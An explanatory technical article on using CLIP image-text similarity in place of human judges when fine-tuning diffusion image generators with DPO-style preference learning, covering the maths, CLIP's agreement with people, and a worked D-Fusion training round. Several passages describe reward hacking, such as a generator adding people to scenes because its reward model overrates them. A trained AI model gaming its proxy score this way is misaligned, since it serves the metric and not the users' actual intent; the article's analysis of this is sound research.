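# CLIP similarity as a substitute for human judges in training image generators, and the risk of reward hacking

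## Text-to-image models, preference learning and reward hacking

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that produces an image to match a written description, called the prompt. Such systems reached a wide public in 2022 with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They are first trained on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. This stage teaches them what pictures with a given kind of caption tend to look like, but not how to get every detail of a new prompt right. Developers therefore often add a second stage, in which the model makes several images for a prompt, a judge marks some as better than others, and further training makes the model more likely to produce images like the better ones.

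The judge can be a person or CLIP, a pair of neural networks from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP can score every image a generator makes at very little cost, which no team of people could do. But its score only estimates what a person would decide, and a generator that trains on the score for long enough may get better at raising it without getting better at drawing what the prompt asks for.

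### From noise to image

Most current text-to-image systems are diffusion models. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to train one. A program adds a little random noise to a real picture at each of many steps, until only noise remains. A neural network is then trained to reverse the process by predicting what a slightly cleaner version of a noisy picture would look like.

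To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again. If x_T is the starting noise and x_0 the finished image, the whole sequence x_T, x_(T−1), …, x_0 is the denoising trajectory. At each step t the network takes the current noisy image x_t and the prompt c and predicts an average for the next image. The program then draws that next image at random from close around the average:

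p(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = a normal distribution with mean μ(x_t, t, c) and a fixed variance for step t

Because the starting noise and these small draws differ from run to run, one prompt yields many different images. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025), which uses CLIP as the judge, took 20 steps per image. Its generator, Stable Diffusion, runs the whole process on a compressed version of the picture and decodes it at the end.

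For the later training, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as a decision. The situation is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the choice is the next image. The reward arrives only once the picture is finished. A program can compute the probability of a single step exactly, but it cannot feasibly compute the probability of a finished image, because that would require summing over every trajectory that could have produced it.

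A text-to-image model given the prompt "a monkey eating a sandwich" may leave out either the monkey or the sandwich. Hu and colleagues tested three common kinds of prompt in which this prompt-image misalignment occurs: an animal doing something, an object with a stated colour and material, and two objects in a stated position. The model that Black and colleagues started from had a success rate of zero on "a dolphin riding a bike". Both groups used older generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1.4, and newer ones may well manage prompts this simple. The cause of the misalignment is the training objective. As Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, the standard diffusion objective trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its training pictures, which does not guarantee that an image will match what the user had in mind.

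A beautiful image can still fail to match its prompt. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues had people compare images and judge separately which was more visually appealing, ignoring the prompt, and which better fit the text.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The second training stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of two images from the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. The preferred image is usually labelled w, for winner, and the other l, for loser. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to collect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper on language models, that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer. The same is surely true of images, since a demonstration would mean painting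 one.

Pairwise comparison is easy, but it can be ambiguous. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one image shows only the monkey and the other only the sandwich, so it is hard to tell which aligns better with the prompt, yet one must still be chosen.

To turn such choices into something a computer can train on, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every image has a hidden score r, the reward, and that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

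p(w beats l) = sigmoid(r(w) − r(l))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88, so the model allows for judges who disagree with one another or with themselves. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability. Because the model gives each image a single score, it cannot represent a judge who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as people may sometimes do when they compare pictures on several qualities at once.

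The older way to use the pairs takes two stages. A developer first trains a separate network, the reward model, to assign scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) then tunes the generator to produce images with high scores. What the tuning maximises is usually this:

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the generator in training, which assigns a probability to every possible image for a prompt, and p_ref is the reference model, an earlier copy of the same generator. "Expected reward" is the average score of the images p produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under p are from those under p_ref, and is zero when the two are identical. β (beta) is the penalty per unit of divergence.

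Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, so a generator whose outputs drift far from these ends up learning from scores that mean little. The penalty also preserves variety, because a generator that only maximizes reward could end up producing a single high-scoring answer. Both reasons also apply to a generator with CLIP as its judge.

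### How the DPO loss follows

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived for language models, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model.

The objective above has an exact best solution. For a given prompt, the ideal generator takes the reference model's probability for each image and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

p_best(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

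Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β makes the generator favor high-reward images more strongly. If two images were equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward image becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it sums over all possible images. But the equation also works backwards, to give the reward in terms of the generator:

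r(x) = β log(p_best(x) / p_ref(x)) + β log Z

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a probability of the recorded choice that contains no reward model at all. Replace the unknown p_best with the generator in training, ask for the recorded choices to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes small:

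loss = −log sigmoid( β log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − β log(p(l) / p_ref(l)) ), averaged over all pairs

The ratio p(w) / p_ref(w) is how many times more likely the winning image is under the model being trained than under the reference copy, and p(l) / p_ref(l) is the same for the losing image. The loss falls when the first ratio rises relative to the second. At the start p equals p_ref, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that w beats l is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, then with β at 1 the predicted chance rises to 0.8 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22.

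The updates give more weight to a pair when the reward implied by the generator's own probabilities still ranks the two images the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. For a finished image, p(w) is the intractable sum over trajectories, so methods for diffusion models use the probabilities of single denoising steps instead.

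The loss formula is the same whether a person or CLIP chose w. Training on pairs labelled by CLIP therefore moves the generator towards CLIP's preferences as efficiently as training on a person's labels moves it towards that person's preferences.

### A fixed set of pairs, or new pairs every round

The original form of DPO runs offline, on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. Wallace and colleagues applied it to images using pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a web application whose users typed prompts and chose between the resulting pictures. After discarding ties, they had 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. On a standard list of prompts, human raters preferred the tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL to the untuned one 70% of the time.

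However, the pictures in that collection came from other generators, namely an earlier test version of Stable Diffusion XL and a model named Dreamlike. A fixed set of pairs always differs somewhat from what the model being tuned produces, and the difference grows as training changes the model. If the tuned model starts making a new kind of mistake, no pair in the set will show it.

Online training closes the gap by working in rounds. In each round, the current generator makes a batch of images, a judge compares or scores them, and the generator is updated before it makes the next batch. Black and colleagues train this way, as do Hu and colleagues, who use DPO. Hu and colleagues take the generator from just before each update as the reference model, so the penalty limits how far the generator moves in each round but does not directly limit its total distance from the original.

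The judge now has to score images as fast as training uses them. Hu and colleagues report that their DPO runs took about 30 hours to get through 25,600 training images on gaming graphics cards. To keep pace, a person would have to judge an image roughly every four seconds for all 30 hours, then start again for the next experiment. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls collecting human feedback during training impractical and treats learned scorers as the scalable replacement, which is the common view in the field.

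### CLIP as the stand-in

CLIP consists of one network that turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and another that does the same for a text. It was trained to bring the vectors of matching images and captions close together, so the closeness of two vectors can serve as a score for how well an image fits a prompt. Scoring requires no human labels and no knowledge of how the image was made. Many other automatic judges are also built on CLIP. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that two widely used ones, HPSv2 and PickScore, are versions of CLIP trained further on records of which images people preferred. Plain CLIP, without that further training, estimates how well an image matches a text, and a developer who uses it as a judge assumes that this estimate tracks what people would choose.

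### Proxy scores and reward hacking

A proxy score is a measurable substitute for the human judgement a developer wants. CLIP's score is one, and so is the output of any reward model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) say in *GARDO* that developers need proxies because it is difficult to write out a true objective for a visual task.

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy score without serving the true goal, or while serving it worse. Definitions differ on whether results must get worse. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reserves the term for cases where scores rise while people judge the images to be worse, and Hong and colleagues likewise require poorer performance on the true objective. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) applies it to high scores without genuine improvement. The broader definition is more practical for a training loop, because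 a month of computing that raises the score without improving the images is a failure even if they get no worse. Neither case involves intent, since the updates reinforce whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* also gives a simple example, with a reward model other than CLIP. The reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people in them, and the generator trained on those scores began adding people to scenes where the prompt had not asked for any. A prompt for an empty beach might then produce a beach with a person on it, and the person would raise the image's score.

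Early in training, the proxy score rose together with PickScore, a second score that played no part in the training. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the proxy levelled off or fluctuated. PickScore is itself a model and can be wrong, so its decline is weaker evidence than a decline in human ratings would be. Still, anyone who watched only the proxy during the early rise would have had no warning that PickScore would later stall or fall.

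A judge's errors matter more in online training than in a one-off evaluation. A scorer that slightly overrates pictures with people in them does little harm when it ranks a fixed collection, because it mislabels a small, fixed number of pairs. In a training loop, those wrong labels make the generator produce more pictures with people, which the same scorer then judges. An automatic judge such as CLIP makes many rounds practical, but each round also trains the generator towards that judge's mistakes. This raises the questions of how far the images can improve before the mistakes take over, and how the people running the loop would find out.

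## What CLIP similarity measures and how often it agrees with people

OpenAI built CLIP to recognise images by learning from ordinary captions instead of a fixed list of labels, not to judge generated images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web to work out which caption belonged to which image. Much of what CLIP gets right and wrong about generated images follows from that task.

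### Training on batches of images and captions

Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N captions. The two networks turn each image and each caption into a vector, which has 512 numbers in the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The program scales every vector to length 1 and measures the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives an N × N table. N entries belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. The update adjusts both networks to raise the similarities of the true pairs and lower the rest.

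Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones, and each batch contained about a billion possible pairings.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) writes the loss out in full. Let s_ij be the similarity of image i to caption j. Half of the loss measures how well CLIP picks the caption for image i:

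image-to-text loss for i = −log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) )

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption out of all N captions in the batch. The other half measures how well CLIP picks the image for caption i out of all N images:

text-to-image loss for i = −log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji / τ) )

The final loss is the average of the two halves over the whole batch:

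loss = (1 / 2N) × Σ_i (image-to-text loss for i + text-to-image loss for i)

The temperature, τ (tau), sets how much a given difference in similarity counts. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, with a lower limit of 0.01.

Suppose a batch has only three image-caption pairs. An image of a monkey eating a sandwich has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.20 to a caption about a bus and 0.15 to a caption about a lighthouse. With τ at 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of 0.74, and the image-to-text loss for this image is 0.31. With τ at 0.01, the right caption gets a probability above 0.999, and the loss is close to zero. So even a small gap of 0.1 between two similarities can produce a probability close to 1.

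### From the cosine to CLIPScore

The similarity in the table is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector v and a text vector c:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The dot product v · c is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and c. The length of v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths makes the cosine depend only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

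Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries with no simple meaning, but made-up vectors with three entries can show the arithmetic. In this example, the entries stand for "monkey", "sandwich" and "eating", and the prompt "a monkey eating a sandwich" has the vector (2, 2, 1). Image A shows a monkey sitting next to a sandwich and has the vector (2, 2, 0). Image B shows a monkey eating something that hardly looks like a sandwich and has the vector (2, 0, 1).

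- Image A: v · c = 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, the lengths are 2.83 and 3, and the cosine is 0.94.
- Image B: v · c = 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, the lengths are 2.24 and 3, and the cosine is 0.75.

Image A scores higher, even though the monkey in it is not eating, because the example assigns a small number to "eating" in the prompt. Whether CLIP's real vectors behave this way has to be tested by experiment.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a published metric:

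CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" reports no negative cosines, and the values mostly ran from about 0 to about 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The paper also recommends putting "A photo depicts" before the text, which slightly improved agreement with people.

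Many papers use the name CLIPScore for the plain cosine. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) gives this as the reason some papers report values around 0.75 and others around 0.3. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (2025) gives the cosine formula for CLIPScore, and *LogicVal* (2026) also uses the name for the raw cosine. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports CLIPScores a little above 3, which fits neither convention. Readers therefore have to check the scale before comparing CLIPScores from different papers.

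The scale does not matter for labelling preference pairs, because multiplying both scores by 2.5 does not change which image scores higher. It does matter in methods that use the score itself as the reward, where multiplying the reward by 2.5 has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty coefficient β by 2.5.

The appeal of CLIP similarity is its speed. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, CLIP could score the 25,600 images in one of Hu and colleagues' 30-hour training runs in under seven minutes.

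CLIP shrinks an image before scoring it, so it may miss faults in small details. The ViT-B/32 version reduces a 512-by-512 image from Stable Diffusion to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes about four-fifths of its pixels, and then divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches. CLIP also limits text to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). *JoLT* (2026), which deals with high-resolution images, left CLIPScore out of its main comparison of alignment metrics because some of its prompts were too long. *LogicVal* avoided the limit by using Long-CLIP, a variant that accepts longer text.

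### Why objects count for more than relations

In a batch of 32,768 captions from the web, very few will mention both a monkey and a sandwich. If the two networks can detect "monkey" and "sandwich", they can match an image of a monkey eating a sandwich with its caption, and the loss for that pair will be low. They would need to distinguish eating from sitting only if the same batch also contained a caption such as "a monkey sitting on a sandwich". Random batches seldom contain such similar captions, so training does little to teach the networks how the objects in an image are related.

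CLIP has the same problem with numbers and negation. In training, a caption about three cats is compared mostly with captions that don't mention cats, so the word "three" does little to help CLIP match the caption to its image. People also rarely write captions about what a picture leaves out, so CLIP has few examples to learn how "no" or "without" should change a vector.

Radford and colleagues found a related effect while choosing a training method. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. It learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Switching from predicting words to matching whole captions with images made learning another four times as efficient. Predicting words in order therefore mostly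 hindered learning to name objects. The text network in the finished CLIP does process words in order, so it could in principle encode who is eating what, but the matching task seldom rewards it for doing so.

If this account is right, CLIP should be good at detecting captions that name the wrong object and bad at detecting captions that name the right objects but get the relation between them wrong. Researchers have tested both predictions.

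Hessel and colleagues ran the object test on 32,000 photographs from the FOIL dataset. Each photograph came with a true caption and a copy of that caption with one noun phrase swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore was higher for the true caption 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People reach about 92% on a slightly different version, in which they see one caption at a time.

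The best-known test for relations is Winoground, which Thrush and colleagues published in 2022. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". One part of the test checks whether the matching image gets the higher score for each caption, which is the job of a judge in preference training. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP got both captions right in 10.5% of the items, compared with 88.5% for people and 25% for guessing. CLIP can do worse than guessing because two captions made of the same words get very similar vectors, so the same image tends to score higher for both captions and one of the two answers is wrong.

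The ARO benchmark, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022), pairs an image with two captions like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP picked the right caption about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and well below its result on swapped nouns.

CLIP can also mistake a written word for the thing it names. It learned from web images, many of which contain text that repeats the caption, so lettering in a picture can count as evidence of what the picture shows. Goh and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP classified the photograph as a Granny Smith with a probability of about 86% before they added the label, and as an iPod with a probability above 99% afterwards. This is a weakness when CLIP is used to score generated images, because a generator could raise its score by writing an object's name in the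 picture.

These experiments are several years old, and newer models trained in the same way may do better. But a released model's weights do not change, so a developer who downloads the 2021 CLIP today gets the same errors, and researchers still allow for them. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) reports CLIP only as a measure of basic alignment. Because models like CLIP often miss fine-grained mismatches, it adds two other scores, one of which comes from asking another model questions about the image.

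### Agreement with people

Hessel and colleagues originally tested CLIPScore on captions for photographs. In one test, they compared its scores with 17,000 human ratings of how well a caption described a photograph. They used a rank correlation, on which 100 means two judges put everything in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. CLIPScore reached 51.2, while the older metric SPICE, which compares a caption with several written by people, reached 44.9. CLIPScore also worked well on clip art, which is reassuring for its use on generated images, since many of them are not photographs.

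In a second test in the same paper, which used pairs of captions, CLIPScore was much better at telling a correct caption from a wrong one than at choosing between two correct ones. When people had written both captions but one was wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the majority of raters 99.3% of the time. When both human-written captions were correct, agreement fell to 56.5%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The raters saw a reference caption instead of the photograph, which puts CLIP at some disadvantage, but the drop is still large.

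In preference training the text stays the same and the images differ, and several groups have measured how well CLIP does at that.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, collected choices from a Discord channel where people used Stable Diffusion. A user typed a prompt, usually got four images back, and picked one for the program to refine. The researchers checked how often users had picked the image with the highest CLIP similarity across 5,000 such choices. They also had people compare 398 pairs of images, each with one from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion.

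Wallace and colleagues tested CLIP on pairs from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, the collection they used for training. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, on the test set of ImageReward, another preference project, and on their own Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2).

All three studies also tested an aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive an image is without using the prompt, but none tested it on the pairs from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. All figures in the table are percentages of choices that match a person's.

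| Test | Guessing | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord choices, mostly one image of four | 26.1 | 31.4 | 32.9 | 42.0 |
| Pairs from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion | 50 | – | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs | 50 | 51.4 | 57.1 | – |
| ImageReward pairs | 50 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 65.3 |
| HPD v2 pairs | 50 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 78.1 |

CLIP matches people's choices a little more often than guessing does, but its gain is only around half that of a second person. On the Discord choices, CLIP gains 6.8 percentage points over guessing, while another person gains 15.9. On the pairs from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion, the gains are 6.8 and 13.5 points. The human figures are also low because people often disagree about pictures, so no judge could be expected to match a stranger's choice every time.

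The size of the CLIP model made almost no difference on the Discord choices. The table shows the result for the ViT-L/14 version. Another large version, with a different kind of image network, reached 33.1%.

An agreement of 57.1% on Pick-a-Pic means that CLIP would disagree with the user on about 43 of every 100 pairs. The pairs in HPD v2, where agreement is 65.1%, are easier because they come from different generators, some much worse than others. Human annotators agreed with each other 93.1% of the time when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, an earlier and weaker system, but only 65.2% of the time when the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. In online training both images come from the same generator, so the pairs are more like the difficult ones. On the ImageReward test set, which contains only Stable Diffusion images, CLIP's agreement is also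 57.1%.

*HPSv3* (2025) compared automatic scorers by how closely their rankings of a set of image generators matched human rankings. CLIP had the weakest correlation with people of all the scorers tested. The best scorer, which the same project had trained on human preferences, reached a rank correlation of 0.94.

Ranking generators is a different task from judging pairs of images, because averaging over many images hides errors on single ones. Partly for this reason, *WeGenBench* (2026) tests metrics separately on pairs that experts have compared and on the metrics' overall ranking of 16 models. Training depends on the pairwise judgments, so a metric that ranks generators reasonably well could still give a poor training signal.

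### Taste or error?

At 57% agreement, CLIP and people often prefer different images. In those cases, CLIP may be wrong about which image fits the prompt better, or it may be right and the person chose the other image because it looked nicer. The second kind of disagreement would not harm a developer who only wants images to match their prompts.

Taste certainly explains part of the disagreement. Annotators for HPD v2 had written instructions to rank the more attractive image first if the other was badly distorted or blurry, even when the other fitted the prompt better. They were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images were about equally appealing. This helps explain why a predictor with no access to the prompt beat CLIP on that set by almost 12 points. CLIP's score of 65.1% is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges alignment. The ImageReward rankings also mix several qualities.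 According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), ImageReward's annotators rated alignment, fidelity and harmlessness separately and then ranked the images by overall quality.

*Exposing Blindspots* shows that CLIP can miss a loss of quality that people notice. In the study, image models edited pictures of cultural subjects from different countries over five steps, and people rated the results. The human quality scores fell by 44.2% on average, while the mean CLIPScore rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on that paper's scale. Across the images, CLIPScore and the human scores had a correlation of 0.42. The pictures got worse in ways that CLIP similarity does not measure, but this is not reward hacking, because none of the models was being trained on CLIP's score.

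Taste is a less convincing explanation on Pick-a-Pic, though. The aesthetic predictor agreed with users only 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, so attractiveness as that model measures it does not explain much of what people chose. The predictor may, however, be a poor guide to what those users found attractive. For some prompts, looking good is also part of what the text asks for. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large collection from real users, contained the word "artstation", the name of a website for professional artists, which people add to get a more polished picture.

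*Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) compared CLIPScore with experts' ratings of how well images matched the simplified texts they were meant to illustrate. The experts rated this alignment separately from other qualities, which kept beauty out of the comparison. The correlation was still weak, at 0.13. It rose to 0.17 after the researchers corrected for some experts being stricter than others, which means that CLIPScore accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. The expert whose ratings best matched CLIPScore had a correlation of 0.25.

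This is only one study, and its texts were hard to draw. One gave a footballer's date of birth and his club, and another listed the products of a city. There is no obvious way to show a date of birth in a picture, so it is unclear what a good match would look like. CLIP would probably do better with a text like "a red bus next to a tree". The correlation would also be lower if most of the images fitted their texts about equally well. The result is good evidence that taste is not the whole explanation, but weak evidence of how large CLIP's error would be on ordinary prompts.

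*JoLT* adds a reason for caution about automatic alignment scores in general. It applied nine of them to the same images, made from 200 prompts. Only scores of the same type agreed strongly, and scores of different types agreed weakly. Two variants of CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.61, so a developer who swapped one for the other would change the labels on many pairs. Some of the prompts were too long for CLIP, which may have made its results worse. *JoLT* based its own main claims about alignment on a study with human users.

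## How a round of online training works with CLIP as the judge

A judge that often disagrees with people can still be useful if developers can consult it thousands of times. Hu and colleagues argue that using CLIP instead of people to judge prompt-image alignment lets a developer run many rounds of online training, in which the generator can gradually adapt to produce images that fit their prompts better. Their method, D-Fusion, is a good worked example because the paper gives pseudocode for a whole round and lists the settings.

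### One round, step by step

D-Fusion adds an image-editing step to ordinary DPO. Leaving that step aside for now, a round goes as follows.

1. The program makes a frozen copy of the current generator, which serves as the reference model for the round.
2. It picks a prompt at random from a list of 40, draws some starting noise and runs the generator for 20 denoising steps. It saves the whole denoising trajectory and the random seed, so that it can repeat the run exactly.
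3. CLIP scores the finished image against the prompt.
4. Once it has 640 scored images, the program groups them by prompt and sorts each group by score.
5. It pairs the top half of each group with the bottom half, in order. In a group of 16, the best image goes with the ninth, the second with the tenth, and so on down to the eighth and the sixteenth. The higher-scoring image in each pair is the winner.
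6. It goes through all the pairs twice, adjusting the generator to make the winners' trajectories more likely relative to the losers'.
7. The updated generator starts the next round.

With 640 images and 40 prompts, each prompt gets 16 images on average, and a round yields at most 320 pairs, usually slightly fewer. The program picks prompts at random, so about half of them end up with an odd number of images, and the pseudocode leaves out the lowest-scoring image for each of those prompts.

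The 30-hour run of 25,600 images therefore had 40 rounds of about 45 minutes each, on graphics cards with 24 GB of memory. CLIP probably takes up little of that time. Hu and colleagues used ViT-H/14, a much larger version than the one Hessel and colleagues timed, but scoring an image takes only one pass through CLIP's image network, while generating it takes 20 denoising steps. To fit the training on the 24 GB cards, Hu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

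### From one preference to twenty updates

Computing the probability of a finished image is infeasible, so a developer could in principle use whole trajectories in the DPO loss instead. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its 20 steps.

The obstacle is memory, because calculating the weight updates normally requires storing the intermediate results of every network pass that went into the loss. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) puts this at about 6 GB for each noisy image, even with LoRA, and more than 100 GB for a whole trajectory, while the graphics cards used in the work had 32 GB.

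D3PO applies the DPO loss to one denoising step at a time, so the program needs the intermediate results for only one step from each of the two trajectories and can delete them before moving to the next. By the same estimate, this takes around 12 GB of memory.

The derivation follows the one for ordinary DPO, with the reward replaced by a quantity called Q. For a step from x_t to x_(t−1), Q is the average reward that the finished image will get if the generator takes this step and continues from there. At each step, D3PO looks for the generator that maximises the expected Q minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best solution has the same form as before:

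p_best(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) = p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) × exp(Q / β) / Z

Solving for Q and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model in place of the reward gives a loss for each step. Here w_t and l_t are the noisy images at step t on the way to the winner and the loser:

loss at step t = −log sigmoid( β log( p(w_(t−1) | w_t, c) / p_ref(w_(t−1) | w_t, c) ) − β log( p(l_(t−1) | l_t, c) / p_ref(l_(t−1) | l_t, c) ) )

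These probabilities are easy to compute, because each step draws the next image from a normal distribution. If μ is the average that the generator in training predicts, μ_ref the one that the reference model predicts and σ_t² the variance, then for either trajectory:

log(p / p_ref) = ( ‖x_(t−1) − μ_ref‖² − ‖x_(t−1) − μ‖² ) / (2σ_t²)

The log-ratio rises as the generator's prediction moves closer to the actual next image. Training on a pair therefore moves the predictions at all 20 steps towards the winner's trajectory and away from the loser's.

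The argument is less exact than the one for ordinary DPO, where Z cancels because both answers have the same prompt. In the stepwise version, Z also depends on the current noisy image. D3PO starts both images in a pair from the same noise, so Z cancels at the first step, but it may not cancel once the two trajectories separate. Yang and colleagues leave Z out of their formula. They also replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model with its average, Q, and argue that this changes little when the reward stays close to that average. That condition is hardest to meet in the early steps, when most of the picture is still undecided.

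D3PO also assumes that if the finished image wins, every step on the way to it was better than the matching step on the way to the loser. Programs that learn board games often credit every move in a won game in the same way. The assumption gives 20 training examples for each label, but some of them are misleading. Hu and colleagues studied how the generator uses the prompt's words during denoising and found that it settles the positions of objects in the early and middle steps and works on details, such as a cat's face, near the end. If an image wins because it contains a sandwich, the late steps that drew the monkey's fur get as much credit as the earlier steps that placed the sandwich.

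The evidence for D3PO therefore comes mostly from experiments. In one set, Yang and colleagues picked the winner by a measurable score, either the image's file size or an aesthetic predictor's output. Over 400 rounds of 80 images each, D3PO raised these scores almost as much as methods that used them directly as rewards.

### The logarithm missing from D-Fusion's formula

Hu and colleagues say that they follow earlier work on DPO for diffusion models, including D3PO. But the loss printed in their paper has no logarithm in front of the two ratios:

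loss at step t = −log sigmoid( β p(w_(t−1) | w_t, c) / p_ref(w_(t−1) | w_t, c) − β p(l_(t−1) | l_t, c) / p_ref(l_(t−1) | l_t, c) )

The DPO derivation does not lead to this formula, because solving for the reward or for Q always produces a logarithm. The difference hardly matters while the generator is close to the reference model. If a step becomes 1% more likely, the ratio rises by 0.01 and its logarithm by 0.00995. The two versions differ more when the changes are larger. The table shows the loss for one step with β = 1.

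| Change since the start of the round | Loss with the logarithm | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Winner's step twice as likely, loser's half as likely | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Winner's step ten times as likely, loser's unchanged | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Loser's step a tenth as likely, winner's unchanged | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The logarithm makes the loss respond equally to a tenfold increase in the winner's probability and a tenfold decrease in the loser's. Without it, the loss would respond far more to the increase.

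The omission may well be a printing error, because the paper does not present the formula as a change to DPO. If the training code used the formula as printed, the effect was probably small, because the reference model is updated every round and the ratios have only two passes through the data to move away from 1. Anyone reproducing the method should check the published code before copying the equation.

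### What sorting by score throws away

CLIP gives each image a score, but the sorted list keeps only the order. Suppose the winner and loser have cosines of 0.350 and 0.300 in one pair, and 0.321 and 0.320 in another. Both pairs start with a loss of 0.69, and the loss formula weights them equally, even though the second pair's gap of 0.001 could easily come from a difference in the background or lighting.

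Pairing the top half of the ranking with the bottom half keeps close neighbours from being paired, since the two images in a pair are always eight places apart in a group of 16. But when all 16 images for a prompt have nearly the same score, all eight pairs are still near-ties, and they count as much as the pairs from any other prompt. The method also produces eight winners even when none of the 16 images shows what the prompt asks for. D3PO's pseudocode lets a human rater prefer neither image, in which case the pair changes nothing, but sorting by CLIP has no such option.

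Some evidence suggests that near-ties are poor training material. In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used PickScore to measure the gap between the two images in pairs that people had already labelled. Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 had small gaps. In a typical pair with a large gap, one image showed the cat the prompt asked for and the other did not. The images in small-gap pairs usually differed only in style, so a different annotator might have chosen the other one.

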